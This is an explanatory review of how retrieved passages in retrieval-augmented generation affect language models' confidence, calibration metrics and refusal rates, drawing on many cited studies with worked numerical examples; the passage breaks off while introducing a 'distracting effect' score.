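# Retrieved context and language model confidence in wrong answers

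## Retrieval, confidence and calibration

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a language model with a search system to answer questions. The search system finds passages that look useful for the question, and the model writes an answer with those passages in its prompt (the text it receives as input). Researchers call answering without the passages, from training alone, closed-book answering. RAG became common because what a model learns in training has gaps and goes out of date, and because a model that lacks a fact often invents one in fluent prose.

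A model's confidence is a numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so that 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 are right. Several studies find that retrieved passages make a model more confident even when they are irrelevant, incomplete or false, so wrong answers look as reliable as right ones. Other studies find no increase in confidence, or find that models refuse to answer more often. Comparing these results requires knowing how each study measured confidence and what it calculated from those measurements, because some standard metrics can change even when confidence does not.

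### From question to answer

A RAG system starts with a question, or query, and a collection of text such as Wikipedia cut into passages. A program called a retriever scores every passage by how well it matches the query. Some retrievers compare words. BM25, a formula that predates large language models, rewards passages that share rare words with the query. Others, such as Contriever, turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are close to the query's. The system puts the *k* passages with the highest scores, often three or five, into the prompt with the question. In *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) call this process "retrieve-then-read", in which the model combines the documents with its internal knowledge when it generates the answer.

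Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, a study of confidence under poor retrieval, put the same steps into symbols. With *q* for the query, *D* for the collection, *R* for the retriever and *f* for the model,

$$P = R(q, D) = \{p_1, \ldots, p_k\}, \qquad (\hat a, \hat c) = f(q, P),$$

where *P* is the set of passages, *â* the answer and *ĉ* the confidence that comes with it. Closed-book answering is the case in which *P* is empty.

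The retriever's score doesn't depend on whether a passage is true or contains the answer. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a basic problem of the technique, because similarity search can return text that misleads the model instead of supporting the answer. Experiments on the subject usually sort passages into four types. The table shows an invented example of each for the question "In which year did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?", whose correct answer is 1932.

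| Type | Relation to the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | Supports the correct answer | "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened to traffic in March 1932, before a large crowd." |
| Relevant but insufficient passage | On the topic, but without enough to answer | "The Sydney Harbour Bridge carries trains, cars, cyclists and walkers between the city centre and the north shore." |
| Irrelevant passage | Has nothing to do with the question | "An octopus has three hearts, two of which pump blood through its gills." |
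| Counterfactual passage | Supports a wrong answer | "After steel shortages had delayed the work, the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened to traffic in March 1936." |

Liu and colleagues divide the relevant but insufficient type into three kinds. The first kind of passage is about the right subject but leaves out the needed fact, as in the table. The second gives the right kind of fact about the wrong subject, such as the opening year of the Golden Gate Bridge, which the model could mistakenly use in its answer. The third shares only the theme, as a history of steel arches would.

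Sorting passages this way requires the correct answer, which is available in an experiment but not to a system in use. A model that has not learned when the bridge opened cannot distinguish the gold passage from the counterfactual one. Both are sufficient context, meaning that a plausible answer to the question can be derived from either passage, whether or not that answer is true.

### Three readings of confidence

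**Token-level confidence** comes from the model's own arithmetic. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question the probability of the chosen option's letter can serve directly as confidence. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a study of medical questions, work with option probabilities of this sort. For an answer in free text, the probability of the whole answer *r* given the input *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *N* tokens:

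$$P(r \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(r^{n} \mid r^{<n}, x),$$

where the condition *r*<sup>&lt;*n*</sup> stands for the tokens already written. The product penalises long answers. Two tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.81; ten such tokens give 0.35, though the model was equally sure of every step. A common repair takes the *N*-th root, which returns 0.9 in both cases. Another token-level method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" as the reply. All of these need access to internal probabilities, and many commercial models do not offer it.

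**Sampling-based uncertainty** needs only the answers. The experimenter sends the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and looks at how much the answers differ. If seven answers out of ten give 1932, the simplest method takes 0.7 as the confidence in 1932. More elaborate methods score how similar the answers are in meaning, so that "1932" and "in the year 1932" do not count as disagreement. Some methods use both kinds of information. Predictive entropy, one of those that Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, examine, draws *B* answers and averages the negative logarithm of their probabilities:

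$$PE(x) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \ln P(r_b \mid x).$$

High values mean that the model gave little probability to each of the answers it produced. Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one answer, which is a burden for a system that has to reply immediately.

**Stated confidence** is the confidence a model reports when asked. In the simplest prompt Liu and colleagues used, the model receives the question and the passages and is asked for a final answer with a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Papers call this verbal or verbalized confidence. It works with any model and is the only one of the three readings an ordinary user is likely to see.

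However, a reported percentage need not behave like a probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of four multiple-choice options, only one of which could be correct, so the four numbers should add up to 100%. Averaged across models, the total ranged from about 135% to 243% when the option appeared in the conversation as the user's answer, and from about 198% to 315% when it appeared as the model's own. The total exceeded 100% with every elicitation method the study tried, including P(True). A model's confidence in the same answer can therefore differ considerably depending on whose answer it appears to be, even without retrieval.

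The three measures of confidence can also differ on a single question. A counterfactual passage may lead a model to answer 1936 in all ten samples, which suggests certainty, while its stated confidence is 60%. A study that finds a rise in one measure therefore has not shown a rise in the others.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

All the measures below require each answer to be marked as correct (*y* = 1) or wrong (*y* = 0). Researchers often mark short factual answers by matching text. Liu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains an accepted answer after both have been put into a standard form. This rule is easy to apply, but it would accept "either 1932 or 1936" when only one of those years is correct.

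Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*. A score of zero is perfect, and Liu and colleagues cite an earlier rule of thumb that anything above 0.25 is unsatisfactory. ECE is noisy when bins hold few answers, and models that often give round numbers such as 90% leave many bins nearly empty. One remedy, used by Ozaki and colleagues, is adaptive calibration error, which sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of answers. Scores are also less precise on smaller test sets. Liu and colleagues put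 the 95% interval around their scores at about ±0.035 for sets of 800 questions and ±0.08 for a set of 150, so a difference of 0.05 between two conditions on the smaller set could easily be chance.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, concerns ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(\hat c^{+} > \hat c^{-}),$$

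with *ĉ*<sup>+</sup> for the confidence of the correct answer and *ĉ*<sup>−</sup> for that of the wrong one. A tie conventionally counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat c_i - y_i)^2.$$

An answer with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and the score depends on both the level of confidence and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

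Mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP) looks at the errors alone. It is the average confidence a model gives to the answers it gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \hat c_i, \qquad I = \{\, i : y_i = 0 \,\}.$$

These measures can give very different results for the same model. A model that is right 40% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.40 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for finding the errors. A second model, also right 40% of the time, might give 0.96 to every correct answer and 0.92 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is about 0.54 and its MCIP is 0.92, so anyone who takes its confidence at face value will trust nearly every answer. Retrieval could therefore raise the confidence of every answer without changing AUROC, as long as the order stayed the same.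 A study that reports only AUROC cannot detect such a rise.

### What a passage should do to confidence

Some rise in confidence is right. A person who half remembers that the bridge opened in 1932 and then reads as much in an encyclopedia should be surer than before. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds, the probability that an answer is true divided by the probability that it is false:

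$$\frac{\Pr(\text{true} \mid \text{passage})}{\Pr(\text{false} \mid \text{passage})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{true})}{\Pr(\text{false})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{passage} \mid \text{true})}{\Pr(\text{passage} \mid \text{false})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the passage was to turn up if the answer is true with how likely it was if the answer is false.

If the closed-book confidence is 0.40, the odds are 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. A passage four times as likely to turn up if the answer is true multiplies the odds by four, to about 2.67, which raises confidence to 2.67/3.67, or about 0.73. A passage that is equally likely either way, like the octopus passage, leaves confidence at 0.40. A passage four times as likely to turn up if the answer is false lowers it to about 0.14. Two independent passages that each multiply the odds by four would justify confidence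 of about 0.91, but if the second was copied from the first, confidence should stay at 0.73 because the copy adds no new evidence.

*Inflation* is a rise in confidence beyond what the passage warrants. A rise from 0.40 to 0.73 is not inflation if the passage is good, but with the octopus passage the whole rise is inflation.

Soudani and colleagues reach similar requirements without the arithmetic, specifying how uncertainty should change between closed-book answering and RAG. If the answer stays the same, uncertainty should fall when the passage supports it, rise when the passage contradicts it, and remain about equal when the passage is unrelated. If the answer changes, the new answer should be less uncertain than the old one when the passage supports the new answer and contradicts the old, and more uncertain when the passage supports the old answer and contradicts the new. These conditions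 assume that the passages are factually correct and do not contradict one another. Counterfactual passages violate the first assumption, and mixing them with gold passages also violates the second.

False passages therefore make inflation harder to establish than irrelevant ones do. Suppose a model can't tell that the 1936 passage is false, and most of what its retriever returns is accurate. Then the passage is real evidence for 1936, and some confidence in the wrong answer is reasonable. To know how much, the experimenter would need the likelihood ratio, which can't be determined from the text alone. With an irrelevant passage the ratio is one by construction, so any rise in confidence in an unchanged answer is unwarranted. If the answer changes, the rise should be measured from the model's earlier confidence in the new answer, which most experiments don't collect. Because models give four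 mutually exclusive options confidences that total well over 100%, Bayes' rule is a poor description of how they produce those numbers and can serve here only as a standard for judging them.

Inflated confidence matters in practice because systems use confidence to decide what to do with an answer. A typical system returns the answer if confidence is above a threshold, searches again if it is middling, and passes the question to a person if it is low. With a threshold of 0.70, an answer with a confidence of 0.40 would trigger another search. If an irrelevant passage raises that confidence to 0.75, the system returns the answer, even though answers like it are still right only 40% of the time.

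Ni and colleagues study a simple rule of this family, in which the model first answers closed-book and says whether it is certain, and the system retrieves documents only if it is not. In their 2024 paper, GPT-4, now an old model, was both certain and wrong on about 37% of all questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, so the rule would have skipped retrieval for all of those errors. Confidence also influences people's decisions. *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) reports earlier research in which users relied heavily on high-confidence answers whether or not they were correct.

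### How the measures can mislead

ECE is the most widely reported measure. It measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it doesn't show which of the two changed when the gap grows. Suppose a single bin has mean confidence of 0.60 and accuracy of 0.40, and adding passages increases the gap from 0.20 to 0.30. Accuracy may have fallen to 0.30 while confidence stayed at 0.60, or confidence may have risen to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 0.40. The ECE is the same in both cases, but only the second is inflation. In the first, the passages misled the model into more errors and its confidence did not change, which is a different fault and needs a different fix.

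Retrieved passages can worsen calibration without raising confidence. When Liu and colleagues added two counterfactual passages to a gold passage on Natural Questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 0.139 to between 0.472 and 0.490, depending on where the gold passage stood in the prompt. Mean confidence stayed about the same as with the gold passage alone, so most of the increase must have come from lost accuracy. One may still fault the model for staying so confident when the passages contradicted each other.

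Measuring only overconfidence still does not show whether accuracy fell or confidence rose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports ECE alongside an overconfidence error, which counts a bin only when confidence exceeds accuracy and weights the gap by the confidence. This reveals the direction of miscalibration. One model in the study had an ECE of 0.141 and an overconfidence error of 0.008, which suggests that it was mostly underconfident. But in the single-bin example above, the overconfidence error would grow from 0.12 to 0.18 if accuracy fell and to 0.21 if confidence rose. Reporting mean confidence and accuracy separately, with and without the passages, would show which had changed.

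Accuracy does not appear in the MCIP formula, but changes in accuracy still affect the result by changing which answers are averaged. Suppose a model gives 60 wrong answers closed-book, 30 with confidence 0.3 and 30 with confidence 0.7. Retrieval then corrects the first 30 and leaves the others unchanged. Mean confidence on wrong answers rises from 0.5 to 0.7, even though retrieval only corrected errors and no remaining answer's confidence changed. This can easily happen, because the answers a model was least sure of are plausibly the ones it most readily replaces when it reads a better one.

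The bias can also run the other way and hide a real increase in confidence. If confidence in 30 wrong answers rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the passages also cause 30 new errors with confidence 0.3, the mean stays at 0.5. A sound comparison uses the same questions with and without the passages and measures the change in confidence where the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) uses a measure close to MCIP and is exposed to this effect. The study took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and kept those each model answered correctly without retrieved passages, which left 74 for GPT-4o and 49 for Llama-3.1-8B. The models then answered with three Wikipedia passages (clean), three false passages written by a language model (misleading), or a mixture. The study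 graded confidence by hand from the wording of each answer, with 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral and 2 for assertive. "Confidence Inflation" is the mean grade of wrong answers under misleading passages minus the mean grade of wrong answers under clean ones. With three false passages, it was 1.607 for GPT-4o and 1.591 for Llama, out of a possible 2.

Those differences are very large, but the two averages cover different errors. The published error rates imply that GPT-4o got about 28 of its 74 questions wrong with clean passages and about 42 wrong with false ones, and the two groups may have no questions in common. The grading also counted any answer that failed to express the correct fact as wrong, so a cautious reply that the passages did not settle the question could be included in the clean average as an error with a grade of 0. That average must have been below 0.4 for the difference to reach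 1.6. Some of the measured inflation in confidence may therefore come from definite false statements replacing hedged non-answers. That would still be bad for the user, but it is different from a model becoming more confident in a mistake it was already making.

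## Refusing and answering when the passages do not hold the answer

A model can also express doubt by refusing to answer, usually with a reply such as "I don't know". A refusal is a cruder signal than a percentage, but it is more useful to the user because it avoids giving a wrong answer. If we assume that a model answers whenever its confidence exceeds some threshold, fewer refusals once it has passages mean that either its confidence has risen or the threshold has fallen, perhaps because the prompt now encourages answering more strongly.

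Fewer refusals are welcome when the passages contain the answer, but suspect when they do not, because such passages provide little basis for answering a question the model would have refused closed-book. A study of refusals therefore has to analyze these two cases separately.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace.

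The standard is strict enough that some contexts labeled "insufficient" would still let a sensible reader guess correctly. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Contexts that contradict themselves without giving a way to choose between the claims are also insufficient.

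To label cases in bulk, Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with instructions and one worked example. The model breaks the question into smaller ones, answers each from the context, and then gives a yes-or-no label. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases, and in 87% without the worked example. A common shortcut, checking whether the text of the correct answer appears in the context, matched in 81% and requires knowing the correct answer. The Gemini method does not, so a system in use can run the same check. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a later system that searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it replies.

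### Fewer refusals with passages

Joren and colleagues applied the rater to three sets of questions. FreshQA (452 questions) covers facts that change over time and comes with web pages that people chose to support the answers. Of its contexts, 77.4% were sufficient. Musique (500 questions) requires a model to combine two to four facts, and 44.6% of its contexts were sufficient. For HotpotQA (500 questions), a retriever supplied five Wikipedia passages per question, and about 44% of the contexts were sufficient. A language model then compared each reply with the accepted answers and marked it right, wrong or a refusal.

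Models refused fewer questions when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident and so more prone to wrong answers.

These totals are weak evidence for that explanation because they mix sufficient and insufficient contexts. Gemini's 100% is its closed-book rate on FreshQA. A model that refused exactly the FreshQA questions with insufficient context would have refused 22.6%, so Gemini's fall to 18.6% is close to ideal in total, but the total does not show whether it refused the right questions. Claude's 52% appears to conflict with the correct rates in the same paper, which imply that Claude answered between 51% and 64% of questions correctly with passages, depending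 on the set. That leaves at most about 49% for refusals and errors together. The paper does not specify which set the 52% comes from, so the size of Claude's drop is uncertain.

Results from insufficient contexts alone would be better evidence. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a Google Research post about the same work, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Gemma, an open Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. However, the two figures probably cover different questions. The paper's charts compare results with no context on a whole question set with results on only the questions whose context the rater marked insufficient, and those questions may well be harder. The difference in difficulty could explain some of the increase, though it is hard to see how difficulty alone would turn so many refusals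 into wrong answers.

Mistral-7B, a small open model, allows a cleaner comparison because the prompts with and without passages both told it to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. On Musique, adding passages reduced refusals from 29.8% to 11.8%, but correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8% and wrong ones fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, refusals rose a little, from 7.6% to 9.2%, and wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%.

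Joren and colleagues also tested five models on the 115 cases with human labels, which removes any error by the rater. The table gives the percentage of right, refused and wrong replies.

| Model | Sufficient: right / refused / wrong | Insufficient: right / refused / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
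| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

All five models refused far more often when the context was insufficient, so they detect missing information to some extent. Each also refused more often than it answered wrongly, whereas Joren and colleagues report the opposite tendency on their larger sets. But when the models answered without sufficient context, most of them were usually wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right in only about 19% of these answers, compared with 85% when it had sufficient context, while GPT-4o was right in 60% of its answers without sufficient context. Only 52 of the cases had insufficient context, so one reply changes a percentage by about two points, and there are no closed-book results for comparison.

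On the larger sets, answering without sufficient context was often the better choice. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right 35 to 62% of the time when they did so. They think most of these correct answers came from what the models had learned in training. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or combined a fact from the passages with one the model already knew. For example, a passage may list the actresses in a film but not the television role in question, which the model can supply from memory. Rater mistakes probably explain only a small share of the correct answers, unless the rater is much less accurate on these multi-step questions than on the 115 test cases, which came mostly from other sets. A system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers, so Joren and colleagues instead combine the rater's label with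 the model's own confidence.

### More refusals, and overconfidence in what remains

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found an apparently opposite result. Models given only unhelpful passages refused questions they could have answered, a fault the paper calls over-refusal. The researchers tested two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B on Chinese questions and Llama-3.1 on English ones, with prompts that contained no passages, ten negative passages (which do not support the correct answer), or a mixture of negative and gold passages.

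Zhou and colleagues tested the model closed-book and sorted the questions into four knowledge states to decide which ones it should be able to answer. A question is "highly known" if the model answers it correctly under various prompts when it always picks the most probable token. It is "unknown" if the model never answers it correctly, even over repeated attempts with random sampling. "Maybe known" and "weakly known" lie between the two. The model should answer highly known and maybe known questions and refuse the rest.

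The rates published for Qwen imply a set of about 300 questions, split almost evenly between those it should answer and those it should refuse. One can also use these rates to calculate how Qwen responded to each half.

| Questions | Passages | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer | None | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Should answer | Ten negative | 14% | 50% | 36% |
| Should answer | One gold, nine negative | 99% | 1% | 0% |
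| Should refuse | None | 1% | 94% | 5% |
| Should refuse | Ten negative | 7% | 56% | 37% |
| Should refuse | One gold, nine negative | 74% | 26% | 0% |

With ten negative passages, Qwen refused more often, but at almost the same rate on questions within its knowledge (36%) as on questions outside it (37%). The refusals therefore prevented many wrong answers but also many correct ones. The passages did even more harm by causing wrong answers, which rose from 22% to 50% on questions the model should have answered. When one of the ten passages was a gold passage, Qwen never refused, even on the quarter of "should refuse" questions that it still got wrong.

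Zhou and colleagues then measured confidence in the answers the models still gave. They sampled 16 answers per question and calculated several scores from them. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The entropy measure uses the whole spread of answers and equals 1 when all the samples agree. They also tried four prompts for getting the models to state their confidence. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for the two sampling measures and one of the prompts on RGB, a set of questions designed to test RAG.

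| Measure | Language | No passages | Ten negative | One gold, nine negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | English | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 |
| Agreement | English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Stated confidence | English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Entropy | Chinese | 0.253 | 0.256 | 0.093 |
| Agreement | Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Stated confidence | Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

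The paper concludes that calibration gets worse when all the passages are negative, and the evidence is strongest for Llama's entropy score. Calibration worsened much less for agreement, which is easier to read as a probability, and it changed little for either measure on the Chinese questions. But for stated confidence, all four prompts gave better Brier scores with ten negative passages than with none, in both languages.

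The improvement from 0.445 to 0.139 rules out widespread inflation for that prompt. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 or more adds at least 0.64 to the sum of squared errors, so a mean of 0.139 means that at most 22% of the scored answers were both wrong and that confident. However, the prompt's results are erratic. Its score on English questions was 0.208 with one gold and nine negative passages, but 0.042 with one gold and nineteen negative. There is no obvious reason why ten more negative passages should help so much, so no single score deserves much weight.

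Zhou and colleagues also plotted accuracy against sampling-based confidence. With ten negative passages, confidence in the remaining answers far exceeded their accuracy, especially on highly known questions, where accuracy had fallen steeply. Yet they report that confidence declined in this condition. These findings can both hold if confidence fell less than accuracy did. The overconfidence would then come from lost accuracy rather than a rise in confidence.

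Zhou and colleagues excluded refusals, which makes these scores even harder to interpret. Qwen answered about 97% of questions closed-book and about 64% when all ten passages were negative, so the scores for the two conditions cover different questions. If the model refuses the questions it was least sure of, its average confidence rises even if its confidence in the remaining answers stays the same. MCIP can rise in the same way when retrieval corrects the least confident errors.

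### Why refusals rise in one study and fall in another

An earlier experiment helps to explain the disagreement, because it varied the relevance of the passages for five models, all now old. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, took 500 questions from Natural Questions and asked each model whether it could answer, and to reply "Unknown" if it could not. Prompts that included documents had ten each. Only the gold documents contained a correct answer. High-related documents came from the top of the search results, weak-related documents were drawn at random from the top 100, and random documents came from anywhere in Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of questions each model declined.

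| Model | No documents | Gold | High-related | Weak-related | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 29.2 | 15.8 | 18.0 | 41.4 | 88.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57.4 | 22.6 | 42.0 | 60.2 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.2 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 61.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.6 | 18.4 | 30.6 | 50.2 | 93.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.8 | 39.6 | 58.4 | 76.8 | 98.4 |

Differences in closed-book refusal rates account for much of the disagreement. High-related documents lowered refusals for ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had refused many questions without documents, and raised them for GPT-4 and Llama-2, which had refused few. Mistral's direction is unclear because another table in the paper puts its closed-book rate at 49.8%. Joren and colleagues' largest drops likewise came from Gemini and Claude, which started at 100% and 84.1%. Gemini's rate could only fall, while Qwen's started at 2.7% and could hardly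 fall further. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern shows that the direction of change is a poor guide to the effect of passages on a model without its closed-book rate.

Relevance has an even clearer effect. All five models declined more questions as the documents became less relevant, and with random documents they declined between 71% and 98%. Relevance cannot explain why Zhou and colleagues saw more refusals than Joren and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues used highly ranked search results as their negative passages, which are relevant but insufficient in the terms used here, although they call them irrelevant. Random documents would probably have produced even more refusals.

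The effect of random documents also depends on whether the prompt lets a model refuse. When GPT-4 was given random documents and allowed to refuse, it said it could not answer 71.4% of the questions. When a separate prompt required an answer, it got 34.4% right with random documents and 34.6% right with none, so it could evidently ignore the irrelevant text. A prompt that demands an answer and a percentage, such as the one Liu and colleagues used for stated confidence, doesn't allow refusal. An irrelevant passage might therefore increase refusals when the prompt allows them but leave a confident answer when it doesn't.

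Model family only partly explains whether retrieved documents make a model refuse more or less often, because the same model can change in either direction. GPT-4's refusal rate on HotpotQA fell from 54.8% to 37.0% when it was given documents from an ordinary search. On Natural Questions, its refusal rate rose from 15.2% to 39.2% when it was given highly related documents that did not contain the answer. Llama-2 stands out because it refused more often with every kind of document, including gold ones.

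The effect of prompt wording is harder to assess. Joren and colleagues' main prompt told models to use only the search results and did not mention refusing. Ren and colleagues let models use both the documents and their own knowledge, and explicitly offered "Unknown" as an answer. A model that takes a ban on outside knowledge literally should refuse more often when the context is insufficient, but it may not take the ban literally if nothing in the prompt suggests that refusing is allowed. Results for Mistral-7B give an idea of how much such details can shift the baseline. It declined 64.0% of HotpotQA questions closed-book in Ren and colleagues' tests, but only 7.6% in Joren and colleagues' tests, which used a later version of the model and a different prompt. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but refusal rates from different papers are clearly not comparable.

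Ren and colleagues concluded that retrieval improves a model's judgment of what it knows, and their data support this for ordinary search results. Without documents, GPT-4 judged 90.2% of its answers correct when only 34.6% were. With retrieved documents, it judged 66.4% correct and 43.6% were. Llama-2 overcorrected when given documents, approving only 5.2% of its answers although 33.4% were correct. Models also got better at deciding whether to answer. Without documents, GPT-4 was right on 39% of the questions it said it could answer and 9% of those it declined. With retrieved documents, these figures rose to 48% and 16%. The gap between them widened, as it did for the other four models.

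That improvement depends on the search finding an answer, and for about 80% of these questions at least one of the ten documents contained one. When the documents were highly related to the question but never contained an answer, GPT-4 was right on 20% of the questions it agreed to answer and 24% of those it declined, so its willingness to answer had become slightly misleading. For the other four models, the difference shrank from 10–19 percentage points to 1–4. Zhou and colleagues write that earlier research had not observed over-refusal, but these results already show it, along with the loss of discrimination that Qwen's rates imply. When the documents are on topic but lack the answer, a model may refuse more or less often than before, and either way its refusals are a poor guide to which questions it would have got wrong.

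## Why some passages change the answer and the confidence

Researchers have proposed four reasons why passages change a model's answers and confidence. The table applies each one to the question of when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, for a model that answers 1932 closed-book with a token-level confidence of 0.40.

| Proposed cause | Prediction for the bridge question |
|---|---|
| **Copying.** The model repeats an answer from the prompt, and repeated text has a high token probability. | The model becomes nearly certain of whichever year the passage gives, so the false 1936 passage produces as much confidence as the true 1932 one. |
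| **Plausible wrong answers.** On-topic text that names a believable wrong answer sways the model more than random text. | A passage that dates the bridge to 1936 changes the answer more often than the octopus passage, or than a passage that dates the bridge to 1836. |
| **Amount of text.** The model treats more text as more evidence, whatever it contains. | The octopus passage raises confidence in 1932, and five such passages raise it further. |
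| **Weak belief.** A weak closed-book belief gives way more easily than a strong one. | The model adopts 1936 more often than a model that started with a confidence of 0.95 in 1932. |

These causes can act together. A model might copy 1936 both because the year is plausible and because its confidence in its own answer was low. But only the amount of text, the cause with the least evidence, would explain higher confidence after a passage with no candidate answer.

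### Copying from the prompt

Phrases that appear once in ordinary text often appear again, and language models learn this pattern. When the prompt contains "opened to traffic in March 1936", the token "1936" becomes a likely answer partly because it already appears in the prompt. Token-level confidence can't distinguish this effect from a judgment that the passage is true.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured copying separately, in small models that operate software tools. When a tool call (a written command to a program) fails and stays in the prompt, the model should become less likely to repeat it. The researchers compared the log-probability of a failed call when it was absent from the prompt, when it was included, and when it was included and marked as failed. For SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model, including the call raised its log-probability by 21.69 nats (natural-logarithm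 units). Marking it as failed should have lowered the log-probability but raised it by another 2.23 nats. Together, the two increases multiply the probability of each token in the call by about 3.4 on average. The correct call, which typically differed from the failed one in one argument name or value, also became more probable, but its log-probability rose by about 13 nats less than the failed call's.

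This experiment tested the cause directly by manipulating copying and measuring probability. However, a tool call is a long string in a fixed format, which probably makes it easier to copy than a year in a paragraph. Llama-3.1-8B is also about 60 times the size of SmolLM2-135M.

Similarly, *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models' sampled answers varied less when the prompt contained an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The models answered each multiple-choice question 50 times, and the answer in the prompt appeared either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, more than 75% of the wrong choices made by seven open models repeated a mistake from the prompt.

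Neither experiment used retrieved passages. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) compared correct, incorrect and absent context on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, sampling 15 answers per question in each condition. Uncertainty fell when correct context turned a wrong answer into a right one, and stayed low when false context turned a right answer into a wrong one. The truth of the context made little difference to how sure the model was, as we would expect if the model were copying from the context. But these comparisons cover only questions where the context changed whether the answer was correct. Uncertainty may have risen on questions the model answered correctly despite false context.

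A model would give a false answer just as consistently if it read the false passage and accepted it as if it merely copied the answer, so low uncertainty does not prove copying. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs text that names an answer while denying or doubting it, as the "failed" label did for the tool calls.

### Plausible wrong answers

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, tested passages of that kind, along with several others, and devised a score for how strongly a passage distracts a model. They first removed every passage that contained or implied the correct answer. They then told the model to answer question *q* from passage *p*, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does not refuse:

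$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - \Pr(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p).$$

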